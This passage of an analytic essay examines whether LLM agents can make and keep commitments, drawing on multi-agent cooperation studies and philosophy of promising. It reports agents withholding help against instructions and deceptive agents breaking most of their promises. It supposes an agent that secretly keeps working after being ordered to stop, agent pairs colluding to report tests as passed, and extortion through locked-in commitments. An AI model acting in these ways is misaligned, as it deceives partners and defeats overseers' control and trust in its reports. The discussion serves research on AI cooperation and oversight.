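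*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) found that some agents withheld help even when there was no penalty for giving it. Ten copies of a model worked on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. An agent that sent a piece kept its own copy. Gemini 2.5 Pro agents completed 79% as many tasks as perfect cooperators would have, and sent some information that nobody had asked for. OpenAI's o3 agents reached only 17%. When software answered all requests automatically, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the other parts of the task. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%.

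Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 and some other models were actively withholding information. The case is weaker for o3-mini, which answered 95% of requests when other agents wrote them but reached only 17% of the maximum when software made the requests. The volume of automatic requests may have been part of the problem. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The models had explicit instructions to cooperate and to maximise the group's revenue, so any model that withheld information was disobeying those instructions. If some agents fail to help even when told to, we should not assume that they will honour unstated obligations.

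### Group norms and punishment

A group can turn an unstated expectation into a rule. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated communities of LLM agents that fished in the same lake. Nobody told the agents how their actions affected their payoffs. After each round, every agent proposed a norm in plain language, and the group voted on which to adopt. Agents could see how others were doing and punish one another at some loss to themselves. A community failed when the fish ran out or the first agent starved, and runs lasted at most 50 rounds.

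They then removed parts of this system. Communities with neither the vote nor information about their peers' success lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Those with only the information lasted 17.6, and those with only the vote lasted 27.1. Communities that started out selfish and had only the vote lasted longest, at 38.2. One likely reason is that agents who can see who is getting rich copy the overfishers. The benefit of voting also depended on the model. With only the vote, GPT-4o's communities lasted 16.7 rounds, while those of the two other models in this comparison averaged 32.3.

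A voted norm is a stated rule, so this is not evidence of implicit commitment. The agents also may not have thought overfishing wronged the others. A known catch limit makes planning easier, whether or not anyone feels bound by it. Protest would be more informative, and the agents' punishments are a form of protest. But Gupta and colleagues switched punishment off only in a version with simple rule-based agents, which then exhausted the lake faster. We don't yet know whether LLM agents need the threat of punishment, and the models in the study, which also included Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, are now old.

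When agents can't punish each other, communication can make a shared resource easier to exploit. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had four agents choose in each round between harvesting apples for themselves and doing the cleaning that kept the apples growing. All four ran on a small model, Gemma-3-12B. Three were told not to exploit others, and the fourth was told to deceive. When the agents could exchange messages, the deceiver's earnings rose from 3.76 to 7.13 points per round, while each of the others' fell from 2.14 to 1.38. The other three had no way to keep the deceiver away from the apples, so they earned less by believing its promises.

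### Why an apology has to cost something

Even agents that mean to cooperate will sometimes fail, and one failure can set off a long series of retaliations, as it does under tit for tat. Rosenstock and O'Connor argue in *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (2018) that an apology can stop this, but only if the apologiser gives something up to make it or it is hard to fake. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) explains that otherwise fake apologisers exploit anyone who forgives them, and forgiving stops being worthwhile.

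Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, calculated how large an apology payment must be. In their model, two players meet for an average of ten rounds. Cooperating costs a player *c* = 1 and gives the partner *b* = 2. Before they start, either player can propose an agreement to cooperate throughout, which costs the proposer *ε* = 0.25, or half that each if both propose. A player who defects can apologise by paying the partner an amount *γ*, and the partner then forgives the player and the agreement continues. A player who defects without apologising pays a penalty of 4, and the agreement ends. Players tend to copy those who earn more, so successful strategies spread.

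Consider an honest player, who proposes agreements and keeps them, and a faker, who accepts agreements, defects every time and apologises every time. The payoffs for a single round, if nobody makes a mistake, are:

| Player and partner | Payoff | If *γ* = 0.5 | If *γ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest player meets honest player | *b* − *c* − *ε*/2 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Honest player meets faker | *γ* − *c* − *ε* | −0.75 | 0.75 |
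| Faker meets honest player | *b* − *γ* | 1.5 | 0 |
| Faker meets faker | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each player is equally likely to meet either type. Honesty then pays better if the first two payoffs add up to more than the last two:

0.875 + (*γ* − 1.25) > 2 − *γ*

2*γ* > 2.375

*γ* > 1.1875

If an apology takes only 0.5 from a faker's payoff, faking is still profitable, because the faker saves 1 by not cooperating and gives back only half of it. If the apology takes 2, faking is unprofitable. In general, faking is unprofitable when *γ* > *c* + 3*ε*/4, or when *γ* > *c* if the fakers propose agreements themselves.

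The simulations, which include accidental mistakes, gave a similar result. When apologizing reduced a player's payoff by less than 1, fakers took over, and players cooperated less than they did without apologies. When it reduced the payoff by more than 1, apology and forgiveness produced more cooperation than punishing every breach with permanent defection. But in one version with a 10% error rate, players did better to let the agreement end once an apology reduced their payoff by more than about 7.

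By the same reasoning, an apology from B would have to make its company lose more than 2, since the company gets 5 instead of 3 when B drops the saving code while A writes its own half. Saying "sorry" takes B a fraction of a second of computing time. Writing the missing code late would be a better apology, and it would also give A what it was waiting for.

### How LLM agents recover from a lapse

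Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found in *Playing repeated games with large language models* that GPT-4, a model from 2023, changed its behaviour when they gave it more information about its opponent.

Messages can supply such information. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also had pairs of agents play a 30-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which each move had a 10% chance of flipping, so an agent that meant to cooperate sometimes defected. In one game without messages, one ordinary agent returned to cooperation just as the other retaliated. By round 20 each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and they defected until the end. In a game with messages, one agent announced that it was defecting but hoped they could both cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in the next round. Across all games, messages raised ordinary agents' chance of returning to cooperation after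 mutual defection from 9% to 22%.

Agents told to deceive used the same channel to keep their partners hopeful. Tirapongprasert and colleagues report that these agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, compared with 1.1% for ordinary agents. A partner can't tell from the words "that was a mistake" whether the agent that wrote them was told to deceive.

Someone with access to the model's internal activity might be able to tell deliberate defections from accidental ones. A classifier was trained on this activity in rounds where a deceptive agent promised to cooperate and then defected. It separated the two kinds of defection perfectly, though only 25 of the 1,261 rounds analyzed were accidents. This could lead to apologies that are hard to fake. But the classifier used activity from the moment the agent declared its move, which is late for a warning, and A's company would not normally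 have access to B's internal activity.

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest study of apologies between LLM agents, *From Apology to Action*. They told two copies of a model how the last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma had gone. Each copy could then send an apology of up to 30 words. After reading each other's messages, the copies chose whether to cooperate in the next round. The study covered 8,640 pairs across four models.

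GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely otherwise. After exploiting a partner who had cooperated, they apologised and then cooperated 96% and 99% of the time, respectively. Their partners then cooperated only 66% and 46% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated 73% of the time if it had apologised for exploiting its partner and 41% if it had not, so its apologies partly predicted whether it would cooperate. Mistral Large 3 also apologised after exploiting its partner, but then cooperated only about half the time. It nearly always apologised when its partner had exploited it, too.

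In a second experiment, agents could also compensate their partner by taking over some of its penalty points. The table covers cases where the apologiser had exploited its partner and gave some compensation.

| Model | Paid compensation | Average payment | Apologiser then cooperated | Partner then cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |
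| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% |

Gemini's results best support the idea that costly apologies work. Gemini cooperated after all 30 apologies, while its partner cooperated in all eight cases where Gemini had paid and in only four of the 22 where it had not. But Gemini chose when to pay, so some other difference between the cases may explain this. With Claude, both agents cooperated in three of the 14 cases with payment and nine of the 16 without. Mistral always paid, and its partner almost never forgave it. The evolutionary model assumes that a player who receives an adequate apology will forgive, but these agents often did not.

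Some failures may come from confusion about the game. The researchers called the two moves Option A and Option B, and Claude and Mistral sometimes recommended the defecting option as a way to cooperate. In one case, Mistral wrote after being exploited, "I regret my choice and aim to rebuild trust for future cooperation." In all 30 cases of this kind in the second experiment, it paid nothing and then defected, although its partner cooperated in 21 of them. This could be manipulation, or a stock apology from a model that has mixed up the options.

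The agents also had little to repair. They had never agreed to cooperate, and the researchers had told them what they had done. Compensation changed the score of a round that was already over, and the experiment ended after one more move. Ufeoshi and colleagues therefore tested whether agents follow up on an apology, which matters for trust, but not whether they make amends for breaking a commitment. Yao and colleagues' negotiation game has real agreements and failures, and agents earned points in 83.3% of the rounds that followed a failed one. But agents can recover in that way by ordering more carefully, without acknowledging that one of them let another down.

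### A test adapted from the experiments with children

The experiments with children suggest how to test all three markers at once. Two agents from different companies work on the new file format. B is halfway through the saving code when its company offers it a better-paid job, which it can take only by stopping at once. If B stops, A's company gets nothing for its own half. This much stays the same in every run. The experimenter varies what has passed between the agents:

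- **Agreement.** A proposed dividing the work, and B accepted in its own words.
- **Reliance.** They agreed on nothing, but each has seen the other build on its code for some time.
- **Earlier job.** They agreed on a different job and finished it. B then began the saving code for its own company's reasons, and A now needs it just as badly.
- **Release.** They agreed as in the first condition, but A has since written, "I still need the code, but you are free to stop."

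The release condition separates commitment from preference because it removes B's obligation to A while keeping A's need for the code, the agents' history and the amount of work B has done the same. An agent that just likes to help, or to finish what it starts, should carry on about as often after release as under the agreement. Suppose B finishes in 80% of runs with an agreement. Finishing in 78% after release would mean the agreement adds almost nothing, while finishing in only 45% would suggest that B had been working partly because it was bound. Comparing the reliance condition with the earlier-job condition would likewise show whether an unstated commitment has any effect beyond familiarity.

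Models readily obey whoever speaks to them, so B might take A's message as a hint to leave. To check for this, a bystander should send the same message in some runs. An agent that understands who has the standing to release it should consider itself free to stop after A's message but not after the bystander's.

B should get ordinary instructions, such as to do good work for its company and deal fairly with others, that don't mention promises. As in the test suggested for the negotiation game, the experimenter should show B the messages again just before it chooses and vary how much the other job pays.

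Researchers should record whether B finishes and, if it decides to leave, whether it asks A, tells A or goes silent, like the puppet in the bead experiment. When B asks, A should answer "No, finish it first" in some runs, and the bystander should give that answer in others. Researchers should also record whether A objects to B leaving. If A holds B to an agreement, it should object when B leaves for better pay but not when the platform shuts B down.

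Testing repair requires a lapse that B knows about and A does not. After B has delivered its code, the software could delete part of it and notify only B. The experimenter would then see whether B tells A before A finds out, and whether B rewrites the missing part even when that takes time it could sell elsewhere. In other runs, B would have left by choice and come back later, which gives it more to apologise for. A would then decide whether to give B the next job, and the experimenter could check whether that decision depends on B's apology or on the code.

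## Whether an AI agent can be a party to a commitment, and what trust in it can rest on

An LLM agent might pass every part of that test without taking on any obligation, just as an actor on stage can promise, protest and apologise convincingly without owing the other characters anything.

Accounts of commitment differ on what else the agent would need. On Singh's account, B needs nothing more, because "Agreed" creates a commitment under the rules that both agents work under. Gilbert requires B to have been ready to be committed, as well as to have said so. For Bratman, any obligation would come from a moral principle such as Scanlon's, which applies only to someone who intentionally gives an assurance. The markers are good evidence of how B will behave, but weaker evidence that it meets these further conditions.

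### Whether a language model can promise

Philosophers have mostly discussed this question for systems that write to people. In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, Cousens asks whether someone who receives a promise by email has really been promised anything, now that a language model may have written the email. On one side of the dilemma Cousens describes, people stop responding to promises they receive online.

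Tiehen argues in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* that language models cannot promise. On this account, a speech act such as promising requires a theory of mind, meaning a causal theory of how beliefs and intentions produce behaviour. Language models lack one, Tiehen says, because they cannot learn or understand causal relations. If this is right, B's "Agreed" was not an agreement, because B could not understand what the word would lead A to expect.

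The doubtful step is the claim about causes. Tiehen supports it by citing the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who holds that observation alone does not reveal what causes what. But B can also intervene, as Pearl recommends, by changing one line of a program and rerunning the tests to see whether the fault has gone. Critics can still deny that B understands the result, but they need a different argument.

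Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that language models cannot be cooperative speakers because we do not owe them the respect we owe cooperative speakers. On this account, cooperative speakers show respect by caring about getting things right for each other, and we ought to respect those who respect us. Anyone unsure what we owe to language models will be equally unsure of the conclusion. The argument also concerns conversations that pass on knowledge, and a binding deal may require less, since two negotiators who despise each other can still sign a contract.

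### What B seems to lack

A more general worry is that B has no will of its own to bind. Michael and Salice (2016), in *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*, call this the "But robots can't commit!" objection. A commitment is supposed to make someone keep their word even when a better option comes along. If a robot's designers program it to take whatever option it values most, a commitment cannot do this. If they program it to keep its word, it seems to be following the program rather than the commitment.

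The second half of this dilemma would also count against people. Someone raised to keep promises is still at the café at noon because she promised to be. Likewise, if B writes the saving code after agreeing to, and would have stopped if A had released it, the agreement explains what B does. But while a person can change her own mind about a promise, B's company can change B's mind for it by rewriting its instructions overnight. In ContractSim, a few added sentences changed how often models broke their contracts.

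Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance*, think machines can be expert at finding the means to a goal but cannot evaluate or reconsider the goal itself. This matters because Bratman's account of joint action requires both partners to intend the goal, and nobody asked B whether the new file format was worth adding. Many employees aren't consulted about their goals either, yet they work together and make each other promises. But an employee can object to the project or resign, while B can do so only as far as its training and its company allow.

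Blame also seems to have little effect on B. If B drops the saving code and A rebukes it, B can apologise without losing anything. According to *beyond bullshit*, a paper on chatbot apologies, chatbots apologise by echoing what people say, and there are reasons to doubt that chatbots have the linguistic and moral agency an apology requires. Strasser and Wilby add that blaming or forgiving a machine appears senseless, and that we have no idea how to punish one.

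On Gilbert's account, however, A has standing to rebuke B whether or not the rebuke hurts, just as a debtor who feels no shame still owes the money. But B's indifference removes one of the usual reasons to expect it to keep its commitment. Michael and Salice suggest that designers could replace that reason with states that play the role of guilt. For example, B might rate every other task lower while it has an unfinished job that a partner is counting on, which would make it more reliable whether or not it felt anything.

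Identifying the debtor is harder. B's company can run ten copies of B, stop them all tonight and start a different model under the same name tomorrow. If the debtor is the run of the program that wrote "Agreed", the company can end the commitment by restarting the program. The debtor can hardly be the underlying model, because many other customers use it, and if A runs on the same model, A would owe the code to itself.

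Attaching the obligation to a role, such as "the agent that works on the document program for B's company", works better. Whichever program fills the role would then have to read the record of what earlier ones agreed to. Contracts bind roles in this way in the system that Milosevic and Rabhi propose, and either a person or an AI agent can fill a role. But a role has no will or feelings, and this solution preserves the commitment by giving up the idea that it belongs to one particular artificial mind.

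B's authority also comes from its company. *Empty Commitments* notes that the theory of software agents separates what an agent can commit itself to from what it can commit others to. B cannot promise A a share of its company's revenue unless the company has allowed it to. If the company never let B divide up work with outsiders, "Agreed" may bind nobody, like the favours that agents in *Trilemma* offered on employees' behalf without their permission. An employee who exceeds her authority can at least make amends with her own time or money, but B can't, because everything it could give A belongs to its company.

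### Arguments for a lesser kind of party

Some philosophers think these objections set the standard too high. Donald Davidson held that nobody can have a single intention without a large web of beliefs. For example, you cannot intend to pour a cup of coffee unless you know that coffee is a liquid and that liquids pour. Strasser and Wilby reply that infants and animals take part in joint action without such a web, and that children acquire it gradually. Searle ties intention to biology, but they suggest that the agency of living beings may be only one of several kinds. Davidson's argument also fits language models poorly, because they can explain a great deal about coffee, though critics doubt that these explanations express beliefs.

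*What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?* (Strasser 2024) describes a minimal form of joint action. The partners need a minimal kind of agency, some ability to anticipate each other, an exchange of information and a minimal sense of commitment. They can have these abilities to different degrees, as when a parent and a small child do something together. Strasser borrows the sense of commitment from Michael, and allows that one partner can have it without the other. In the most minimal case, only the human has it. *Quasi-Sociality*, by Strasser and Schwitzgebel, likewise places such interactions somewhere between using a tool and dealing with another person.

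This fits an engineer who works with B. She expects B's code, feels that she ought to review it promptly, and acts jointly with B in Strasser's sense even if B feels nothing. It fits A and B less well, because if the human supplies the sense of commitment, two agents working without a human may have none. Strasser and Wilby limit their claim to interactions between humans and machines and leave interactions between machines to future research. To extend the idea to A and B, someone would have to show that B is itself moved by the belief that A expects the code.

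Michael and Salice give an example of how such a sense could grow. Polly and Pam, two factory workers, always smoke together on a balcony during their coffee break, and one day Polly does not turn up. Although they never agreed to meet, Polly will feel that she owes Pam an explanation, and more so if they have met for years, if Pam relies on Polly's lighter, or if Pam has to climb five flights of stairs. An engineer could program B to respond to the same three things: how long A has worked with B, how much of A's code depends on B's, and how much effort A has put in.

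That would not settle whether B owes A anything. Michael and Salice deliberately leave open whether robots can really commit, and aim for robots that people treat as committed. This is a reasonable goal for engineers. Michael and Salice suggest that a patient might take her pills regularly because she feels committed to her robot nurse, but a company could use the same feeling to sell her things.

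A joint commitment may require still more. *Joint commitments and group identification in human-robot interaction* (Salice and Michael, 2017) points out that the concept involves a group, so people would have to see themselves and the robot as members of one. Likewise, A and B would each have to take "we" to mean the two of them, although they work for different companies.

Perhaps being a party is a matter of degree. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, reject the search for a single threshold between agents and everything else, and propose studying separate dimensions of agency. B might then be able to make and keep agreements without being an appropriate target for blame. This describes B more accurately than a yes or no, but A's company still needs to know whom to ask for compensation.

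Companies show that a party to a commitment need not be a single living person. A company has no body or feelings, but it makes binding agreements, and others can sue it if it breaks them. It remains bound even after every employee who worked on the agreement has left. However, a company has assets to lose, a registered identity and officers who understand what they sign, and B has none of these. A legislature could create a register of agents and require each to carry insurance. Strasser and Wilby mention liability insurance as something to investigate. If B had it, A's company could recover its losses, but B's company would pay the premiums.

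### The companies as the parties

If B's company pays for B's failures anyway, it may be simpler to say that the two companies are the parties and their agents only carry out the agreement. Milosevic and Rabhi take a similar approach, describing people and AI agents in the same formal terms but keeping their legal responsibilities separate.

A tribunal in British Columbia took a similar view in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about refunds for bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. The case concerned a false statement, but the same reasoning could apply to a promise.

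On this view, the objections about will, blame, identity and authority are much weaker. B's company can decide what it wants, has a reputation and money to lose, and still exists when B's program stops. If the company authorised B to divide up the work, B's "Agreed" was the company's agreement, and A's company is owed the saving code.

But suppose B's company never authorised B to make agreements. A's company has written its half because of what B said, and ends up with 0 instead of the 1 it would have had if nobody had written anything. B's company denies having promised anything, and B has nothing to pay with. Löhr (2025) argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that chatbots create gaps of this general kind, where nobody can rightly be held responsible for what happened. Löhr finds these gaps more convincing than those that critics attribute to autonomous weapons, where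 some cases may just be accidents. A rule could close the gap in the running example by making any company that lets its agent negotiate with outsiders responsible for what the agent agrees to, unless the company has told them the limits of the agent's authority.

The view also implies, oddly, that "Agreed" would create no obligation between two agents working for the same company, because a company cannot owe code to itself. The company could cancel the arrangement whenever it liked. The broken promise about the bypass check in CooperBench would be a fault in the work, like ignoring one's own to-do list. Two human employees of one company can owe each other something, so anyone who holds this view must accept that agents differ from employees in this respect.

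Even if the agents are not parties, they have to handle claims about as carefully as parties would. They may exchange dozens of messages while everyone at both companies is asleep. A may have to release B on its company's behalf, and B has to know whether A has that power. Wei and colleagues' rule about standing therefore matters whether or not the agents are parties. Symons and Abumusab describe an AI system from Google that attends meetings for absent users, and ask what would happen if everyone sent one. The companies could then be bound by agreements that no person had read. On Gilbert's account, they would be jointly committed only if what their agents know in common counts as the companies' common knowledge.

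### Relying on B and trusting it

Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) separates trust from mere reliance. Kant's neighbours could tell the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Katherine Hawley's *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014) explains the difference in terms of commitment. We trust people to do something when we believe they have a commitment to do it and we rely on them to meet it. We distrust them when we believe they have the commitment but do not rely on them to meet it.

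On Hawley's account, neither trust nor distrust makes sense where there is no commitment. Michael and Salice describe Frank, whose phone battery dies when he needs the address of a party, and who gets angry as though the phone had betrayed him. Frank was wrong to rely on the phone, but he had nothing to distrust. Raul Hakli extends this to robots in an abstract in the Collective Intentionality Conference's *Norms and commitments in human-robot cooperative interactions* (2020). He argues that robots are not proper subjects of commitments or proper objects of trust, even if they behave like cooperative partners, because they are not autonomous in the sense that responsibility requires. If he is right, A's company can rely on B but can trust only B's company.

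Checkable work, contracts, ledgers and reputations support these two attitudes to different degrees.

| What A's company has | Support for relying on B | Support for trusting B's company |
|---|---|---|
| Saving code that it can test | Strong, for whatever the tests cover | Little, and little needed |
| An enforced contract | Strong, if dropping out costs more than it gains | Shows a commitment, perhaps only to pay |
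| A ledger of promises | Weak, unless B consults it before acting | Shows what the company has promised and to whom |
| A good reputation | Fair, if B's model and instructions stay the same | Stronger if the company kept promises at a loss |

Testing does the most to reduce the need for trust. The best team in CooperBench's rerun had a lead that combined both halves and tested the result, so the lead did not have to rely on what the other agent said. But A's company can test only code that exists, so if it learns at noon that B never started, testing is too late to help.

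A ledger identifies the commitments, which helps with the first half of Hawley's definition, but it does not show whether anyone will meet them. Reputation helps with that second half, but it is attached to a name, and B's company can change the model or the instructions behind that name without telling anyone. People may also give reputation too much weight. Michael and Salice cite an experiment in which gossip influenced how much people cooperated even when they could have observed the facts directly.

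There can sometimes be better grounds for relying on a machine than for trusting a person. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible when others believe that the party making it will follow through. One of its examples is an AI system credibly committed to erasing any private information it receives. A human negotiator cannot offer to forget what she has learned. If A's company can inspect the program that deletes B's memory, it does not need to judge B's character.

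Trust would be most useful where inspection is hardest. Baier emphasises that people who trust someone leave something they care about to that person's discretion. A's company leaves matters to B's discretion whenever the work raises a question nobody anticipated, such as how to save a damaged file. The company cannot test B on a problem it has not thought of. It could ask B's company to answer for the whole result, which leaves the discretion with B but gives someone a reason to supervise B. Many users do not take even that precaution. Bryson (2026) complains in *The Limits of Artificial Agency* that people "blithely give password and credit card control to systems no one has validated".

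### When a peer and an authorised person disagree

Suppose B's company learns that the saving code may corrupt customers' files and orders B to stop. On Gilbert's account, the order does not release B from its joint commitment with A. If developers had trained B to give such commitments great weight, B might finish the code before stopping, or secretly keep working on it. B would then be harder for its company to control because of the same steadiness that makes it a good partner for A.

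In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models. Bishop's *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (2026) reports that the draft bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The draft had not yet shaped any model's training. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that Microsoft intends the code to guide development from 2027.

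An agent under these rules would stop when its company told it to, whatever it had promised A. Stopping does not have to cancel the debt, because B can stop at once and tell A that it has, and B's company can still owe A's company something. B has to understand that only A's side can release it from owing the saving code, but that an authorised person at B's company can always tell it to stop writing that code. An agent that had learned to ignore its manager's attempts to cancel a promise to Alice might also wrongly ignore the manager's order to stop.

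The two companies could write this into their agreement and let either one stop its agent at any time. But B's company could then wait until A had delivered, order B to stop, and collect 5 instead of 3. If B's company had to pay A's company 3 units each time, as under the contract described earlier, it would have no reason to do this, and B would still stop whenever it was ordered to.

The payment also makes a company slower to stop an agent that is doing real damage. The companies could waive it for emergencies, but then each would be tempted to call any change of plan an emergency. They would need an arbitrator to decide whether an emergency was real, but that could happen after B had stopped. The alternative is to let B judge whether the order to stop is justified while B is still running.

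Agents that keep their commitments to each other can harm other people by doing so. A and B might agree to report each other's tests as passed. They could show every marker while keeping this agreement, and A might even protest if B told the truth. Gilbert would say that, like Ulrich and Vance, they owe it to each other to keep lying, although neither ought to. Incentives do not remove the problem. In one CoopEval game, two sellers cooperate by not undercutting each other's prices, which benefits them but harms their customers.

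*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" for reasons like these, and warns that it can enable extortion. This can happen in the variant of the running example where neither half adds value alone. Once A has written its half, A's company gets 3 if B writes and −4 if B does not. B's company gets 3 if B writes and 1 if B does not, so a threat to withhold B's half would not normally be believable. But suppose B's company can lock B into withholding it unless A's company pays 5 units. A's company then gets −4 if it refuses and 3 − 5 = −2 if it pays, so it will pay. If B's company had instead used the same lock beforehand to guarantee that B would write, A could have started work without any risk.

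The ban on hidden reasoning would help people notice such arrangements, but only if the reasoning that models display is complete. When models broke their announcements in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, their displayed reasoning often did not mention the announcements. Companies could also deny their agents the authority to promise each other secrecy, so that an agreement to hide failed tests would bind neither agent. But they could not forbid every promise of confidentiality, because A's company may have to show B unreleased code before the two halves can work together, and will want B to promise not to share it. People at both companies would have to decide in advance which secrets an agent may keep and who may still ask to see them.
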